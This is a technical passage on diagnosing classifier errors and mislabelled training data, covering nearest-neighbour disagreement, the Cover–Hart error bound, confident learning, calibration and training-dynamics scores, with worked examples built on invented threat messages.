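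This measure is 0 if every label matches the best-fitting class and 1 if the labels fit no better than random ones. A misclick and a defensible label on an ambiguous image can raise it equally, and Marks and colleagues say their estimate includes every source of label noise and uncertainty. A later measure in *The Art of Misclassification* (2025) also focuses on how uncertain an item's class is given its features. It describes the overlap between classes, but an analyst would still have to train the classifier on more data to find out which errors disappear.

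## Comparing a misclassified item with its nearest neighbours

An analyst can investigate why a classifier got a particular message wrong by finding the labelled messages most similar to it, then checking how close they are and which labels they have. Measures of a whole class or dataset can't explain an individual error.

The method needs an embedding, a set of labelled items to search (usually the training set) and a choice of $k$. If the item is in that set, the search has to skip it.

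### Measuring a neighbourhood

The basic measure is neighbour disagreement. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Empirical Study of Instance Hardness*, call it kDN, for "k-disagreeing neighbours", and define it as

$$\mathrm{kDN}(x) = \frac{|\{x' \in N_k(x) : y(x') \neq y(x)\}|}{k}.$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours and $y(x)$ is the reference label. If the ten messages closest to the mislabelled arson threat all have the label "threat", its kDN is 1.

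Every item has $k$ nearest neighbours, even if nothing in the training set resembles it, so kDN needs a measure of distance beside it. Let $\bar{d}_k(x)$ be the average distance from $x$ to its neighbours. Dividing by the typical value for labelled items gives a relative distance,

$$r(x) = \frac{\bar{d}_k(x)}{\operatorname{median}_{x'}\, \bar{d}_k(x')}.$$

A value of 1 is typical, while a value of 3 means that the nearest examples are three times as far away as usual.

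Two more measures are useful when there are three or more categories. If $q_c$ is the share of neighbours with label $c$, the entropy

$$H(x) = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

shows how mixed their labels are, and $q_{\hat{y}}$ is the share whose label matches the classifier's prediction. Suppose a scanned page has the label "letter" and the classifier answers "memo". If all ten neighbours are memos, kDN is 1, the entropy is 0 and every neighbour matches the prediction. If two are memos, four are invoices and four are forms, kDN is still 1, but the entropy is about 1.5 and only a fifth of the neighbours match. The first case suggests a wrong label, and the second suggests an odd page. With two categories these measures add nothing, because a misclassified item's prediction is always the other label and $q_{\hat{y}}$ equals kDN.

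Another approach is to compare the classifier's predictions for the neighbours rather than their human labels. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) defines "Neighbor Similarity" as the extent to which neighbours receive the same prediction as the item, and "Boundary Status" as the number of other predictions among them. These measures show whether a small change to the item would change its prediction. They don't show whether the prediction is correct, and the paper notes that similarity can be high in a region where the classifier makes the same wrong prediction for everything.

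Image captions have no fixed categories, so kDN doesn't apply to them. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) instead compares an image and its caption with neighbouring image–caption pairs. It reports detecting wrong captions over 3% better than earlier methods across eight datasets.

### From patterns to causes

Kabra, Robie and Branson (2015), in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, look for the training examples that most affect a wrong prediction, which need not be the most similar in content. In principle, one could find an example's influence by training the classifier twice, with the example in one class and then in the other, and seeing how much the prediction changes. Doing this for every example would take too long, so Kabra and colleagues use a shortcut. They train a set $V$ of classifiers on random resamples of the data and measure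 how often these classifiers give the mispredicted item $x$ and a training example $x'$ different answers:

$$D(x, x') = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{h \in V} \mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq h(x')].$$

A small $D$ means a large influence. With 11,407 examples, one version of this calculation took 22 seconds to set up and then 2 seconds to compare one item with 1,000 others.

Kabra and colleagues interpret the results in three ways. If the influential examples have wrong or inconsistent labels, label noise caused the error. If no example has much influence, the training data lacks similar examples. If many correctly labelled examples from both classes have influence, the features probably don't separate the classes in that region.

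Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, also run the classifier on the neighbours. If a neighbour has the same label as the misclassified item and the classifier gets it right, the classifier has learned the region and the original error is unexpected. If the classifier gets that neighbour wrong too, it may not fit the data well. When a neighbour has a different label and the classifier gets it right, they take this as a sign that the item is an outlier or lies near a class boundary. They applied the scheme to a network that misclassified 3,139 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Of the three nearest neighbours of each misclassified photograph, almost half had a different label and were classified correctly.

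That figure is a share of neighbours, so it doesn't mean half the errors came from outliers or boundary cases. The scheme also treats the test labels as correct, although a mislabelled photograph would produce the same pattern.

Neither scheme covers all the causes, but their readings can be combined with the definitions of the causes into a single table:

| Pattern | Suggested cause | Invented example | What else could produce it |
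|---|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours, nearly all with another label | Label error | "I'm going to burn your shop down on Friday" | A correctly labelled item from a rare subgroup of its class |
| Close neighbours with mixed labels | Ambiguity or annotation inconsistency | "You'll regret this" | An embedding that misses the relevant difference |
| No close neighbours | Data scarcity | "I will put antifreeze in your horse's water" | A garbled item |
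| Items with the same label are far away and far from each other | Within-class variance | "We'll slaughter your lot on Saturday, 4–0 at least" | Too few examples of a fairly uniform class |
| Close neighbours, nearly all with the item's label | Model limitation | "He wants to hurt you and I want to help" | A labelling mistake repeated across all of them |

The football message fits two rows. It is far from other harmless messages, as within-class variance would predict, but its closest neighbours are real threats, so its kDN is near 1. A mislabelled threat would have the same kDN, so only someone who reads the message can tell the two apart.

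### A scheme for estimating label errors

One published method turns neighbours' labels into numerical estimates, but only of label errors. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, compare each item's label with those of its two nearest neighbours. They assume that all three items have the same correct label, which they don't need to know, and that errors in the observed labels are independent.

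For the invented messages, let $p$ be the share that really are threats, $a$ the probability that a real threat has the label "threat", and $b$ the probability that a harmless message has that label. The method uses three frequencies: how often a message has the label "threat" ($m_1$), how often its nearest neighbour does too ($m_2$), and how often all three messages do ($m_3$). Under the assumptions,

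$$m_1 = pa + (1-p)b, \quad m_2 = pa^2 + (1-p)b^2, \quad m_3 = pa^3 + (1-p)b^3.$$

There are three equations and three unknowns. The solutions for $a$ and $b$ are the two roots of $t^2 - st + u = 0$, where

$$s = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2}, \qquad u = s\,m_1 - m_2.$$

Suppose 196 of the 1,000 messages have the label "threat". For 162 of these, the nearest neighbour has the label too, and for 146, both neighbours do. The roots are then about 0.90 and 0.02. If real threats get the label "threat" more often than harmless messages do, $a$ is the larger root, and $p$ is about 0.2. So annotators missed about 10% of the 200 real threats and wrongly marked 2% of the 800 harmless messages as threats, which makes about 36 label errors. Label errors can therefore explain at most 36 of the classifier's 100 disagreements, and fewer if the classifier repeated some of the annotators' mistakes.

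Ambiguity can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose half of all messages belong to groups on which careful annotators split 70/30 in favour of "threat", and the other half to groups on which they split 30/70. The frequencies are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.185, and the roots are 0.7 and 0.3. The method therefore estimates that 30% of the labels are wrong, although no annotator made a mistake. This is the two-worlds problem again, and the method avoids it only by assuming that every item has one correct label.

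### Attributing the 100 disagreements

To assign a cause to each of the 100 disagreements, an analyst could apply the table with $k = 10$ and these rules, in order:

1. If a message's neighbours are more than twice as far away as usual, it has no close neighbours. Check the five nearest messages with the same label. If they are also unusually far from each other, assign the error to within-class variance, and otherwise to data scarcity.
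2. If at least eight of the ten neighbours have the other label, assign it to label error.
3. If three to seven do, assign it to ambiguity or inconsistency.
4. If two or fewer do, assign it to model limitation.

The cut-offs are arbitrary until someone checks them against known cases. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) used a similar rule to find software issue reports filed under the wrong type. It flagged a report if at least a set number of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different type, and tried every threshold from 10 to 20. Students had read 3,000 reports and agreed on which types were wrong, so the researchers could compare the reports flagged at each threshold with the students' judgements.

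Suppose the rules produce the group sizes below. Reviewers then read ten messages from each group and decide whether the label is wrong, both labels are defensible, or the label is clearly right.

| Cause assigned by the rules | Messages | Label wrong (of 10) | Both labels defensible (of 10) | Label clearly right (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | 40 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Ambiguity or inconsistency | 20 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
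| Data scarcity | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Within-class variance | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Model limitation | 20 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The analyst scales each group's result up to the size of the group. If group $g$ has $N_g$ messages, and reviewers find $m_g$ label errors among the $n_g$ they read, the estimated total is

$$\sum_g N_g \frac{m_g}{n_g} = 20 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 28.$$

The neighbours alone suggested 40 label errors. By the same calculation, 23 messages are ambiguous and 49 are model errors.

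Reviewers can judge a label by reading the message, but they can't see why the classifier failed, so the neighbours are the only evidence about what caused the 49 model errors. They point to data scarcity for 7, within-class variance for 8 and model limitation for 14. The other 20 have clear, correct labels but lie among messages with the opposite label or with mixed labels, as the football message does. These are best reported as model errors of unknown cause. Adding similar examples and retraining would show which came from too little data.

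The estimate of 28 label errors has a standard error of about 6, so the true number could plausibly be from 16 to 40. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the group of 40 items, of which reviewers read only 10. If they read the other 30, the standard error would fall to about 2.

### How well neighbour disagreement predicts errors

Smith and colleagues tested which properties of an item correlate with misclassification. They ran nine standard learning algorithms on 64 datasets containing more than 190,000 items, and defined an item's hardness as the share of the nine that misclassified it. In the 57 datasets from a public repository, 5% of items were misclassified by all nine algorithms, and 17% by at least half. The table shows how strongly hardness correlated with four of their seven measures, with kDN averaged over every $k$ from 1 to 17.

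| Measure | 57 repository datasets | 7 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| How typical the item's features are of its class | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Size of the item's class relative to the largest | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Number of items covered by the same decision-tree rule | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Combining all seven measures raised the correlations only to 0.89 and 0.73, so the others add little to neighbour disagreement.

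Part of this correlation of 0.85 comes from the choice of algorithms, because two of the nine are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which misclassify an item when its neighbours have another label. But the other seven work differently, and two algorithms out of nine are very unlikely to produce such a high correlation alone.

Items with high kDN are likely to be misclassified, but kDN doesn't show why. Smith and colleagues put items in a "high overlap" group if their features fitted another class better and, on average, more than 80% of their neighbours had a different label. An item also qualified if a decision tree could classify it correctly only by overfitting. The algorithms misclassified about 83% of these items, compared with 3.4% of items with no overlap. When they removed high-overlap items from the training data, average accuracy on the repository datasets rose from 78.5% to 79.8%.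 Smith and colleagues call the removed items "possibly mislabeled or noisy", but removing correctly labelled items from a region where classes overlap could have the same effect.

On the seven other datasets, the algorithms also got 16.1% of the no-overlap items wrong. The neighbours of those items mostly had the same labels as the items themselves, which is the pattern expected from model limitation. All nine algorithms ran with default settings, so tuning might have fixed some of these errors.

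### Whether people can tell the neighbours apart

A misclassified item and its nearest neighbour may have different labels because the embedding has missed a real difference between them. Liu, Lin and colleagues checked this in *Debugging and Explaining Metric Learning Approaches* (2022), using a network trained to place pictures of the same class close together and three picture collections (birds, cars and clothes). They picked 60 "confusion pairs", in which a picture's nearest neighbour belongs to a different class, and 60 "mis-similar pairs", which are far apart although they belong to the same class. Two computer science graduate students judged each pair and discussed any they disagreed on.

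| | People agree with the network | People disagree with the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Different classes, close together** | 31: people can't tell them apart either | 29: people can see the difference |
| **Same class, far apart** | 18: they look very different | 42: they look alike |

Each cell suggests a different explanation. If people can't tell two pictures of different classes apart, the pictures may lack the necessary information, or one may have the wrong label. If people can easily tell them apart, the error is in the network. Pictures of the same class that look very different are evidence of within-class variance. If pictures look alike to people but are far apart in the embedding, the error is again in the network.

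The results depend on the expertise of the people comparing the items. The students could not tell the birds apart in 15 of the 20 confusion pairs, compared with 6 of the 20 pairs of cars. An ornithologist would probably have distinguished more of the birds, which would have moved some pairs from "ambiguous" to "model error". The estimated differences between the collections are also imprecise, because each collection had only 20 pairs.

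Liu and colleagues then used neighbours to suggest new labels, giving closer neighbours more weight. When they deliberately changed 10% of the training labels, the method recovered the right label for 83% to 92% of the changed items. Its suggestions for the original labels were sometimes less reliable. People checked the suggestions for a few classes per collection and confirmed between 50% (for clothes) and 100% of them, depending on the collection and on whether a class's suggestions mostly pointed to one new label or to several.

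### Do similar items have the same label?

All these readings depend on items close together usually having the same correct label. Zhu and colleagues call this property *clusterability*. A dataset has it for a given $k$ if every item and its $k$ nearest neighbours belong to the same true class. The condition gets harder to meet as $k$ grows, so their method uses only two neighbours. *Beyond Images* (2022) warns that even the two-neighbour condition may fail when the features are lower quality.

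An analyst can test the assumption on a small scale by carefully labelling a few hundred messages and counting how often a message and its two nearest neighbours among them all have the same label. If they do for 95% of messages, disagreement among neighbours is informative, but if they do for only 70%, many correctly labelled messages will look suspicious. The percentage should be somewhat higher for the full dataset, where neighbours are closer.

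Sometimes the assumption fails because the categories overlap. In *Label Noise in Context*, Desmond, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2020) describe a system that checked internet forum questions sorted by topic. It flagged a question in the "health" category as possibly belonging in "fitness". The question's neighbours included questions from both categories about when to eat around exercise. Relabelling that one question would not have helped much, because someone first had to decide where such questions belong.

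### Does the embedding capture what the label depends on?

The simplest way to compare two pictures is pixel by pixel, but this can give poor neighbours. Bilgin and Gunestas looked up the three nearest neighbours of a photograph of a cat in CIFAR-10. Comparing raw pixels returned a deer and two birds, while comparing features from inside their network returned two cats and a deer.

Negation is a common problem in text. A harmless message such as "I won't hurt you" may have ten real threats as its neighbours, and under the rules its correct label would count as an error. Sentiment causes a similar problem, because glowing and scathing reviews of the same film share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

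Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, measured how much the choice of embedding matters. They changed some of the labels in a dataset and ranked items by the share of their nearest neighbours with the same label ($1 - \mathrm{kDN}$). The embeddings came from either BERT, a language model they had trained on the altered labels, or Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from 2024 without such training. With 5% of labels changed at random, detection accuracy on search-result snippets in eight topics was 85.3% with BERT and 51.2% with Llama. On film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative, the figures were 65.0% and 24.2%. Llama's embeddings probably reflect what a review is about more than whether it is favourable. Newer general-purpose embeddings may do better.

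Training the embedding on the task helps a lot, but it can make the comparison circular. If a network confuses frogs with deer, its internal features will place some frogs among the deer, and those deer will then seem to justify the network's answer. In one of Bilgin and Gunestas's examples, a network classified a frog as a deer, and nine of the frog's eleven neighbours in the network's own features belonged to other classes. These neighbours can't show whether the picture is unusual or the network represents it badly. A second embedding from an unrelated model can help to distinguish the two.

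Neighbours can also show which features affect an embedding. Kabra and colleagues compared misclassified ImageNet photographs with their most influential neighbours and noticed that the backgrounds matched. This suggested that the network relied heavily on the background.

To test an embedding for the invented task, an analyst could take 50 messages and write two variants of each. One would be a paraphrase, and the other would have a small edit that reverses the label, such as an added "not". If the edited version is often closer to the original than the paraphrase is, close neighbours provide little evidence about the correct label.

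Another option is to have a model read the neighbours instead of counting their labels. *Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations* (2026) presents SAGE, which checks labels produced by a language model. SAGE gives a judge model a few similar examples before the judge scores each label. The paper reports that this consistently improved error detection in classification, image captioning and text generation. It also gives a mathematical argument that similar examples raise the scores of correct answers and lower those of wrong ones. A judge that reads the text could in principle detect a "not" that the embedding missed, but wrong labels among the examples could make its scores less accurate.

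### Are the neighbours' label errors independent?

An item's neighbours are good evidence of whether its label is wrong if labelling errors are independent of each other. If 10% of labels are wrong, for example, the chance that at least eight of ten neighbours are mislabelled is less than one in a million. A correctly labelled message among messages of its own kind will therefore almost never look like a label error.

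A mistake that annotators share can reverse what kDN indicates. Suppose again that every annotator believes a threat must name its target, so "I'm going to burn the place down tonight" and all the messages like it are labelled "not a threat". If the classifier correctly answers "threat", the message's kDN is 0, and the rules classify the disagreement as a model limitation. If one annotator instead understood the guidelines and labelled one of these messages correctly, that message has a kDN of 1 and looks mislabelled. The problem is worse if the classifier learned the same mistake, because it will agree with the wrong labels and none of these messages will be among the 100 disagreements. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) makes the same point about any method that flags labels by comparing them with a model's predictions.

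Experiments confirm that shared mistakes are harder to find. Desmond and colleagues used neighbours as a filter on labels that an ensemble of classifiers had flagged, dropping a flag if the label was the most common one among the item's neighbours. They inserted two kinds of errors into five collections of short texts. Some items got a random wrong label, and others got the wrong label that a trained classifier considered most plausible, which imitates a confused annotator. They took neighbours from the last layer of a network trained on the altered data. For one of their ensembles, the results were:

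| Inserted errors | Precision without filter | Precision with filter | F1 without filter | F1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Plausible | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and F1 gives equal weight to precision and to the share of wrong labels found. For plausible errors, the filter raised precision but missed so many wrong labels that F1 fell. Desmond and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned some of the wrong labels, which distorted its embedding. When they used a general-purpose embedding for the filter instead, F1 barely changed, at 0.66.

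Dang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also tried "concentrated" errors, changing the labels of items that lie close together.

| Embedding (search snippets) | Random, 5% of labels | Concentrated, 5% | Random, 20% | Concentrated, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the altered labels | 85.3% | 47.6% | 93.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general-purpose | 51.2% | 41.7% | 71.4% | 79.8% |

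Concentrating the errors hurt detection much more with BERT than with Llama, and with 20% of labels changed, BERT's advantage disappeared. An embedding trained on suspect labels can learn their mistakes, while a general one avoids this but may miss the distinction between the labels. It seems sensible to use both kinds and read the items on which their results differ.

Another response is to weight each neighbour's vote by how reliable its label seems, as Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024) do in *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*. But if the reliability score depends on agreement with nearby labels, it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. A more direct test is to have people from outside the original team relabel every message in some neighbourhoods. If the new labels differ from the old ones throughout a neighbourhood, the original errors were not independent.

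### Rare classes

If threats make up 10% of the labelled messages, about nine in ten neighbours of a threat will be harmless in a region where the two classes are thoroughly mixed. Randomly chosen neighbours would also give the threat a kDN of about 0.9, so this high score is not strong evidence of a label error. A harmless message in the same region has a kDN of only about 0.1.

Souza, Sabourin and colleagues (2022), in *Local overlap reduction procedure for dynamic ensemble selection*, correct for this by dividing kDN by $p_o$, the share of the dataset that belongs to the other class. They then squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

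$$v = \frac{\mathrm{kDN}(x)}{p_o}, \qquad \mathrm{KDNi}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + v}.$$

The method also adds a tiny constant to kDN so that it is never exactly 0. For the threat, $v = 0.9/0.9 = 1$, and for the harmless message, $v = 0.1/0.1 = 1$. Both get a score of 0.5, which is what random neighbours would produce. A harmless message with nine threats among its ten neighbours stands out, with $v = 9$ and a score of 0.9.

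With this correction, if 10% of messages are labelled "threat", none of them can score above about 0.53, even if all their neighbours are harmless. A harmless message wrongly labelled "threat" will therefore never look very suspicious, so an analyst needs a separate cut-off for each class. Souza and colleagues designed the score to help choose between classifiers on imbalanced data, not to find wrong labels.

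Rarity alone may matter less than rarity combined with overlap. In Smith and colleagues' repository datasets, the nine algorithms misclassified 3.8% of minority-class items with no overlap, almost the same as the 3.4% for all items with no overlap. With high overlap, they misclassified 88% of minority-class items and 83% of all items.

### Duplicates and the choice of $k$

Duplicates can make one label count several times. Bilgin and Gunestas list the eleven nearest neighbours of a misclassified iris flower, and two of the closest four have identical measurements and the same label. If the second is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence. A chain letter forwarded 50 times could supply all ten nearest neighbours of a message, and if someone labelled it once and copied the label, those ten labels reflect only one decision. Duplicates can also hide scarcity, because 50 copies of one threat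 against a horse look like plenty of data on animal threats. Removing duplicates before the search avoids both problems, but the analyst should first check whether any copies have different labels, since these are evidence of inconsistent annotation.

kDN is unreliable with very few neighbours. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random and all of a correctly labelled item's neighbours belong to its true class. With $k = 1$, the neighbour has a different label 10% of the time. With $k = 3$, at least two of the three neighbours have a different label 2.8% of the time. With $k = 11$, at least six of the eleven do about 0.03% of the time.

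A larger $k$ includes neighbours further from the item. If the training set contains only six threats against animals, at least nine of the fifteen nearest neighbours of another such threat must be about something else. If those nine are harmless messages about pets, kDN is at least 0.6, even though the six relevant examples are all labelled correctly.

The best $k$ depends on the data. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* reports similar performance for every $k$ from 15 to 30 and attributes this to the size of its dataset. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on search snippets declined beyond $k = 20$, while accuracy on film reviews rose with $k$ before levelling off. Smith and colleagues avoid choosing a single $k$ by averaging kDN over many values of $k$. For a single message, comparing kDN at different values of $k$ may be more useful than averaging. If kDN is 0 for the nearest five neighbours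 and 0.7 for the nearest thirty, the message probably belongs to a small subgroup.

Souza and colleagues also count how many items are closer to $x$ than the nearest item with a different label, a measure that doesn't require $k$. The count is large for an item deep inside its own class and usually zero for a mislabelled one. However, a single wrong label nearby can reduce it to almost zero, because it depends entirely on the nearest item with a different label.

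### Nearest neighbours and the irreducible error

Neighbour disagreement can also help estimate the irreducible error. With $k = 1$, the average kDN over a dataset is the error rate of the *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which gives each item the label of its closest neighbour. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, this error rate is at most twice the irreducible error.

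For two categories, the reasoning is short:

1. Let $e^*(x)$ be the error floor for item $x$, so that its label is the less likely one with probability $e^*(x)$.
2. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to $x$, so its label is a second, independent draw with the same probabilities.
3. The nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong when the two draws differ, which happens with probability $2e^*(x)(1 - e^*(x))$.
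4. Averaging over all items gives

$$\mathrm{Err}^* \le \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{NN}} \le 2\,\mathrm{Err}^*(1 - \mathrm{Err}^*) \le 2\,\mathrm{Err}^*.$$

For "You'll regret this", with its 60/40 split, the floor is 40% and the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong 48% of the time.

Reading the bound in the other direction gives a range for the floor:

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2\,\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{NN}}}}{2} \le \mathrm{Err}^* \le \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{NN}}.$$

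If 10% of the invented messages have a nearest neighbour with a different label, the irreducible error would be between 5.3% and 10%, so 53 to 100 misclassifications per 1,000 messages would be unavoidable. Ambiguity or random label errors would cause these misclassifications, but the bound can't separate the two causes.

With limited data, only the upper end of this range is reliable, apart from sampling error. It holds because no classifier, including nearest-neighbour, can have an average error below the floor. The lower end depends on the neighbour being practically identical to the item. Suppose every message is clear and correctly labelled, but the training set is so sparse that the nearest neighbour is often a message of a different kind. The nearest-neighbour error could still be 10%, and the formula would put the floor at 5.3% or more, when the floor is really zero and scarce data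 causes all the errors.

Adding data reduces this problem slowly. If the items spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^d$ times as many items. For 10 dimensions, that is about 1,000 times the data. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Real items usually vary along far fewer, but that can easily be more than 10.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) proves that a complete metric space guarantees the factor of two for every distribution of labelled data if and only if it meets one condition. Whenever the irreducible error is zero, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error must approach zero as the dataset grows. Ordinary distance between fixed-length embeddings meets this condition, so in practice dataset size is the bigger concern.

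Even with unlimited data, the bound would apply to the embeddings, not the messages. For example, an embedding that ignores word order gives identical coordinates to a threat and a harmless warning made of the same words. No classifier that uses only the coordinates can get both right, so the lowest achievable error rate is higher for the embeddings than for the text.

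## Using the classifier to find wrong labels

A classifier's probabilities are also evidence about whether a label is correct. If a message is labelled "not a threat" and the classifier gives "threat" a probability of 98%, someone should reread the message. But the classifier learned from the same labels it is being used to check. A network trained on "I'm going to burn your shop down on Friday" with the wrong label "not a threat" may have memorised that label, and will then give it a high probability.

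The usual remedy is held-out prediction. An analyst splits the data into four parts, trains on three, predicts the fourth, and rotates until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. This works for isolated labeling mistakes, but not for a mistake that annotators made throughout the data, because the model learns the same mistake from the other three parts.

Guo's ImageNet figures give an idea of how many wrong labels escape. One standard network, ResNet-50, misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. Since 11.1% of all the labels are wrong, the network's disagreements contain roughly

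$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.28}{0.111} \approx 63\%$$

of the wrong labels. For the rest, the network predicted the wrong label itself. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong raises the share of wrong labels to 61%, but by the same calculation those images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. The analyst doesn't need unanimity to get this result. When Guo ranked images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the label and took the same number from the bottom, 58% had wrong labels.

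### Confident learning

Flagging every disagreement treats a 51% prediction like a 99% one. It also works badly when a classifier is habitually more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore set a separate threshold for each class:

1. Compute held-out probabilities for every item.
2. For each class $j$, average the probability of $j$ over the set $X_j$ of items labelled $j$. This average is the threshold:
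$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x).$$
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the item out.
4. Count the items in a matrix, with a row for each given label and a column for each class found in step 3.
5. Flag the items whose row and column differ.

In an invented set of ten messages, four are labeled "threat", and the classifier gives them "threat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The other six are labeled "not a threat", and their "threat" probabilities are 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.9. The threshold for "threat" is the average of the first four probabilities, 0.65. The threshold for "not a threat" is the average of the other six messages' "not a threat" probabilities (0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.1), which is about 0.68.

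| Given label | Counted as threat | Counted as not a threat | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Not a threat** | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the mislabelled message with a probability of 0.9 is the one about burning down the shop. Confident learning correctly flags it. The message it leaves out, at 0.6, could be "You'll regret this", which a simple disagreement rule would have flagged. But the flagged message in the top row could be "I will put antifreeze in your horse's water". It is correctly labelled "threat", but the training data has so few threats against animals that the classifier gives it a probability of only 0.2, and confident learning can't distinguish it from a label error.

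The matrix also gives an estimate of the total number of label errors. Scaling each row to sum to the number of items with that label turns the bottom row into 1.2 and 4.8, so the estimate is $1 + 1.2 = 2.2$ errors among the ten messages. If only the shop message has a wrong label, the estimate is more than twice the true number.

The threshold for a rare class can be well below one half. If the threshold is 0.4 for "threat" and 0.9 for "not a threat", confident learning counts a message labelled "not a threat" as a threat when the classifier gives "threat" a probability of 0.45, even though the classifier's prediction matches the label. Confident learning can therefore flag some of the 900 messages on which the classifier and the annotators agree.

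The method assumes that every item has one true label and that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class. Annotators can then confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but they must be equally likely to do so for sharp and blurred photographs. In the invented example, annotators would have to miss veiled threats as often as blatant ones, which is hard to believe.

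Under this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the label errors exactly, even if every probability is somewhat off. The main condition is that no probability is on the wrong side of its threshold. The antifreeze message breaks this condition because the classifier gives "threat" a probability of only 0.2, when an ideal classifier would give it a high one. So the guarantee fails on rare items, which are the ones the analyst most needs it for.

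The method flags some labels because categories overlap. It estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". Missiles are projectiles, so these labels are wrong only if the task asks for the most specific category.

### Calibration

Classifiers tend to give low probabilities to members of rare classes, so a detector that relies on confidence flags those members because they are rare. The antifreeze message is an example. The thresholds in confident learning are one correction for this, and *calibration* is another. A classifier is calibrated if, of all the messages to which it gives an 80% chance of being threats, about 80% are threats. A common way to calibrate a trained classifier is to adjust its probabilities to match the frequencies in a separate set of labelled items.

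Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested calibration on 19 collections of texts and tabular data. The labels came from simple rules, such as marking a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", and between 3% and 50% of them were wrong. Without calibration, four detectors disproportionately removed items from minority classes, but with it they removed minority and majority items at about the same rate. In a collection of text messages that was 90% legitimate, the five most suspicious messages before calibration were all labeled "spam", and three of them were correctly labeled. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had labeled legitimate.

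Calibration also significantly improved the final result for all four detectors. To assess this, the researchers removed the suspicious items, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured its loss on clean test data, rather than counting the label errors found. A detector can do well on this measure by removing fewer useful examples, whether or not it catches more errors. The researchers also chose how many items to remove using clean labels, which a project with doubtful labels may not have.

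Calibration helped with only a few dozen items, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. The quality of those items mattered more than their number. When the calibration set had the same kind of label errors as the training set, the comparison by Chibane and colleagues shows about as many losses as gains, so the benefit seems to have mostly disappeared. They interpret these results, which were no worse than without calibration, as a sign that calibration helps regardless of noise.

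### What training history adds

Networks train in repeated passes through the data, called epochs. They usually learn patterns shared by many items first and memorise exceptions later. A wrong label is often an exception, so the classifier may predict a different label for several epochs before it learns the wrong one. The table shows the probability that a hypothetical classifier gives to the label recorded for each message.

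| Message and its label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Average | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill you", threat (right) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| "I'm going to burn your shop down on Friday", not a threat (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| "I will put antifreeze in your horse's water", threat (right) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

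By the fifth epoch all three messages look fine. The average over the epochs flags the shop message without held-out predictions, but it makes the antifreeze message look almost as bad.

One widely used score, the *area under the margin*, averages how far the label is ahead of its strongest rival. If $\hat{p}_t(c \mid x)$ is the probability of class $c$ at epoch $t$, then over $T$ epochs

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat{p}_t(y \mid x) - \max_{c \neq y}\hat{p}_t(c \mid x)\right).$$

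The three messages score 0.70, −0.36 and −0.28. A negative score means that another class was ahead on average.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many such scores on images and tabular data. Each method could flag as many items as there were wrong labels, and the benchmark counted the wrong labels it missed. No method was best everywhere, but one was near the top in every setting. It averages each class's probability over all epochs and then compares the label with its strongest rival on a logarithmic scale:

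$$S(x) = \max_{c \neq y} \log \bar{p}(c \mid x) - \log \bar{p}(y \mid x).$$

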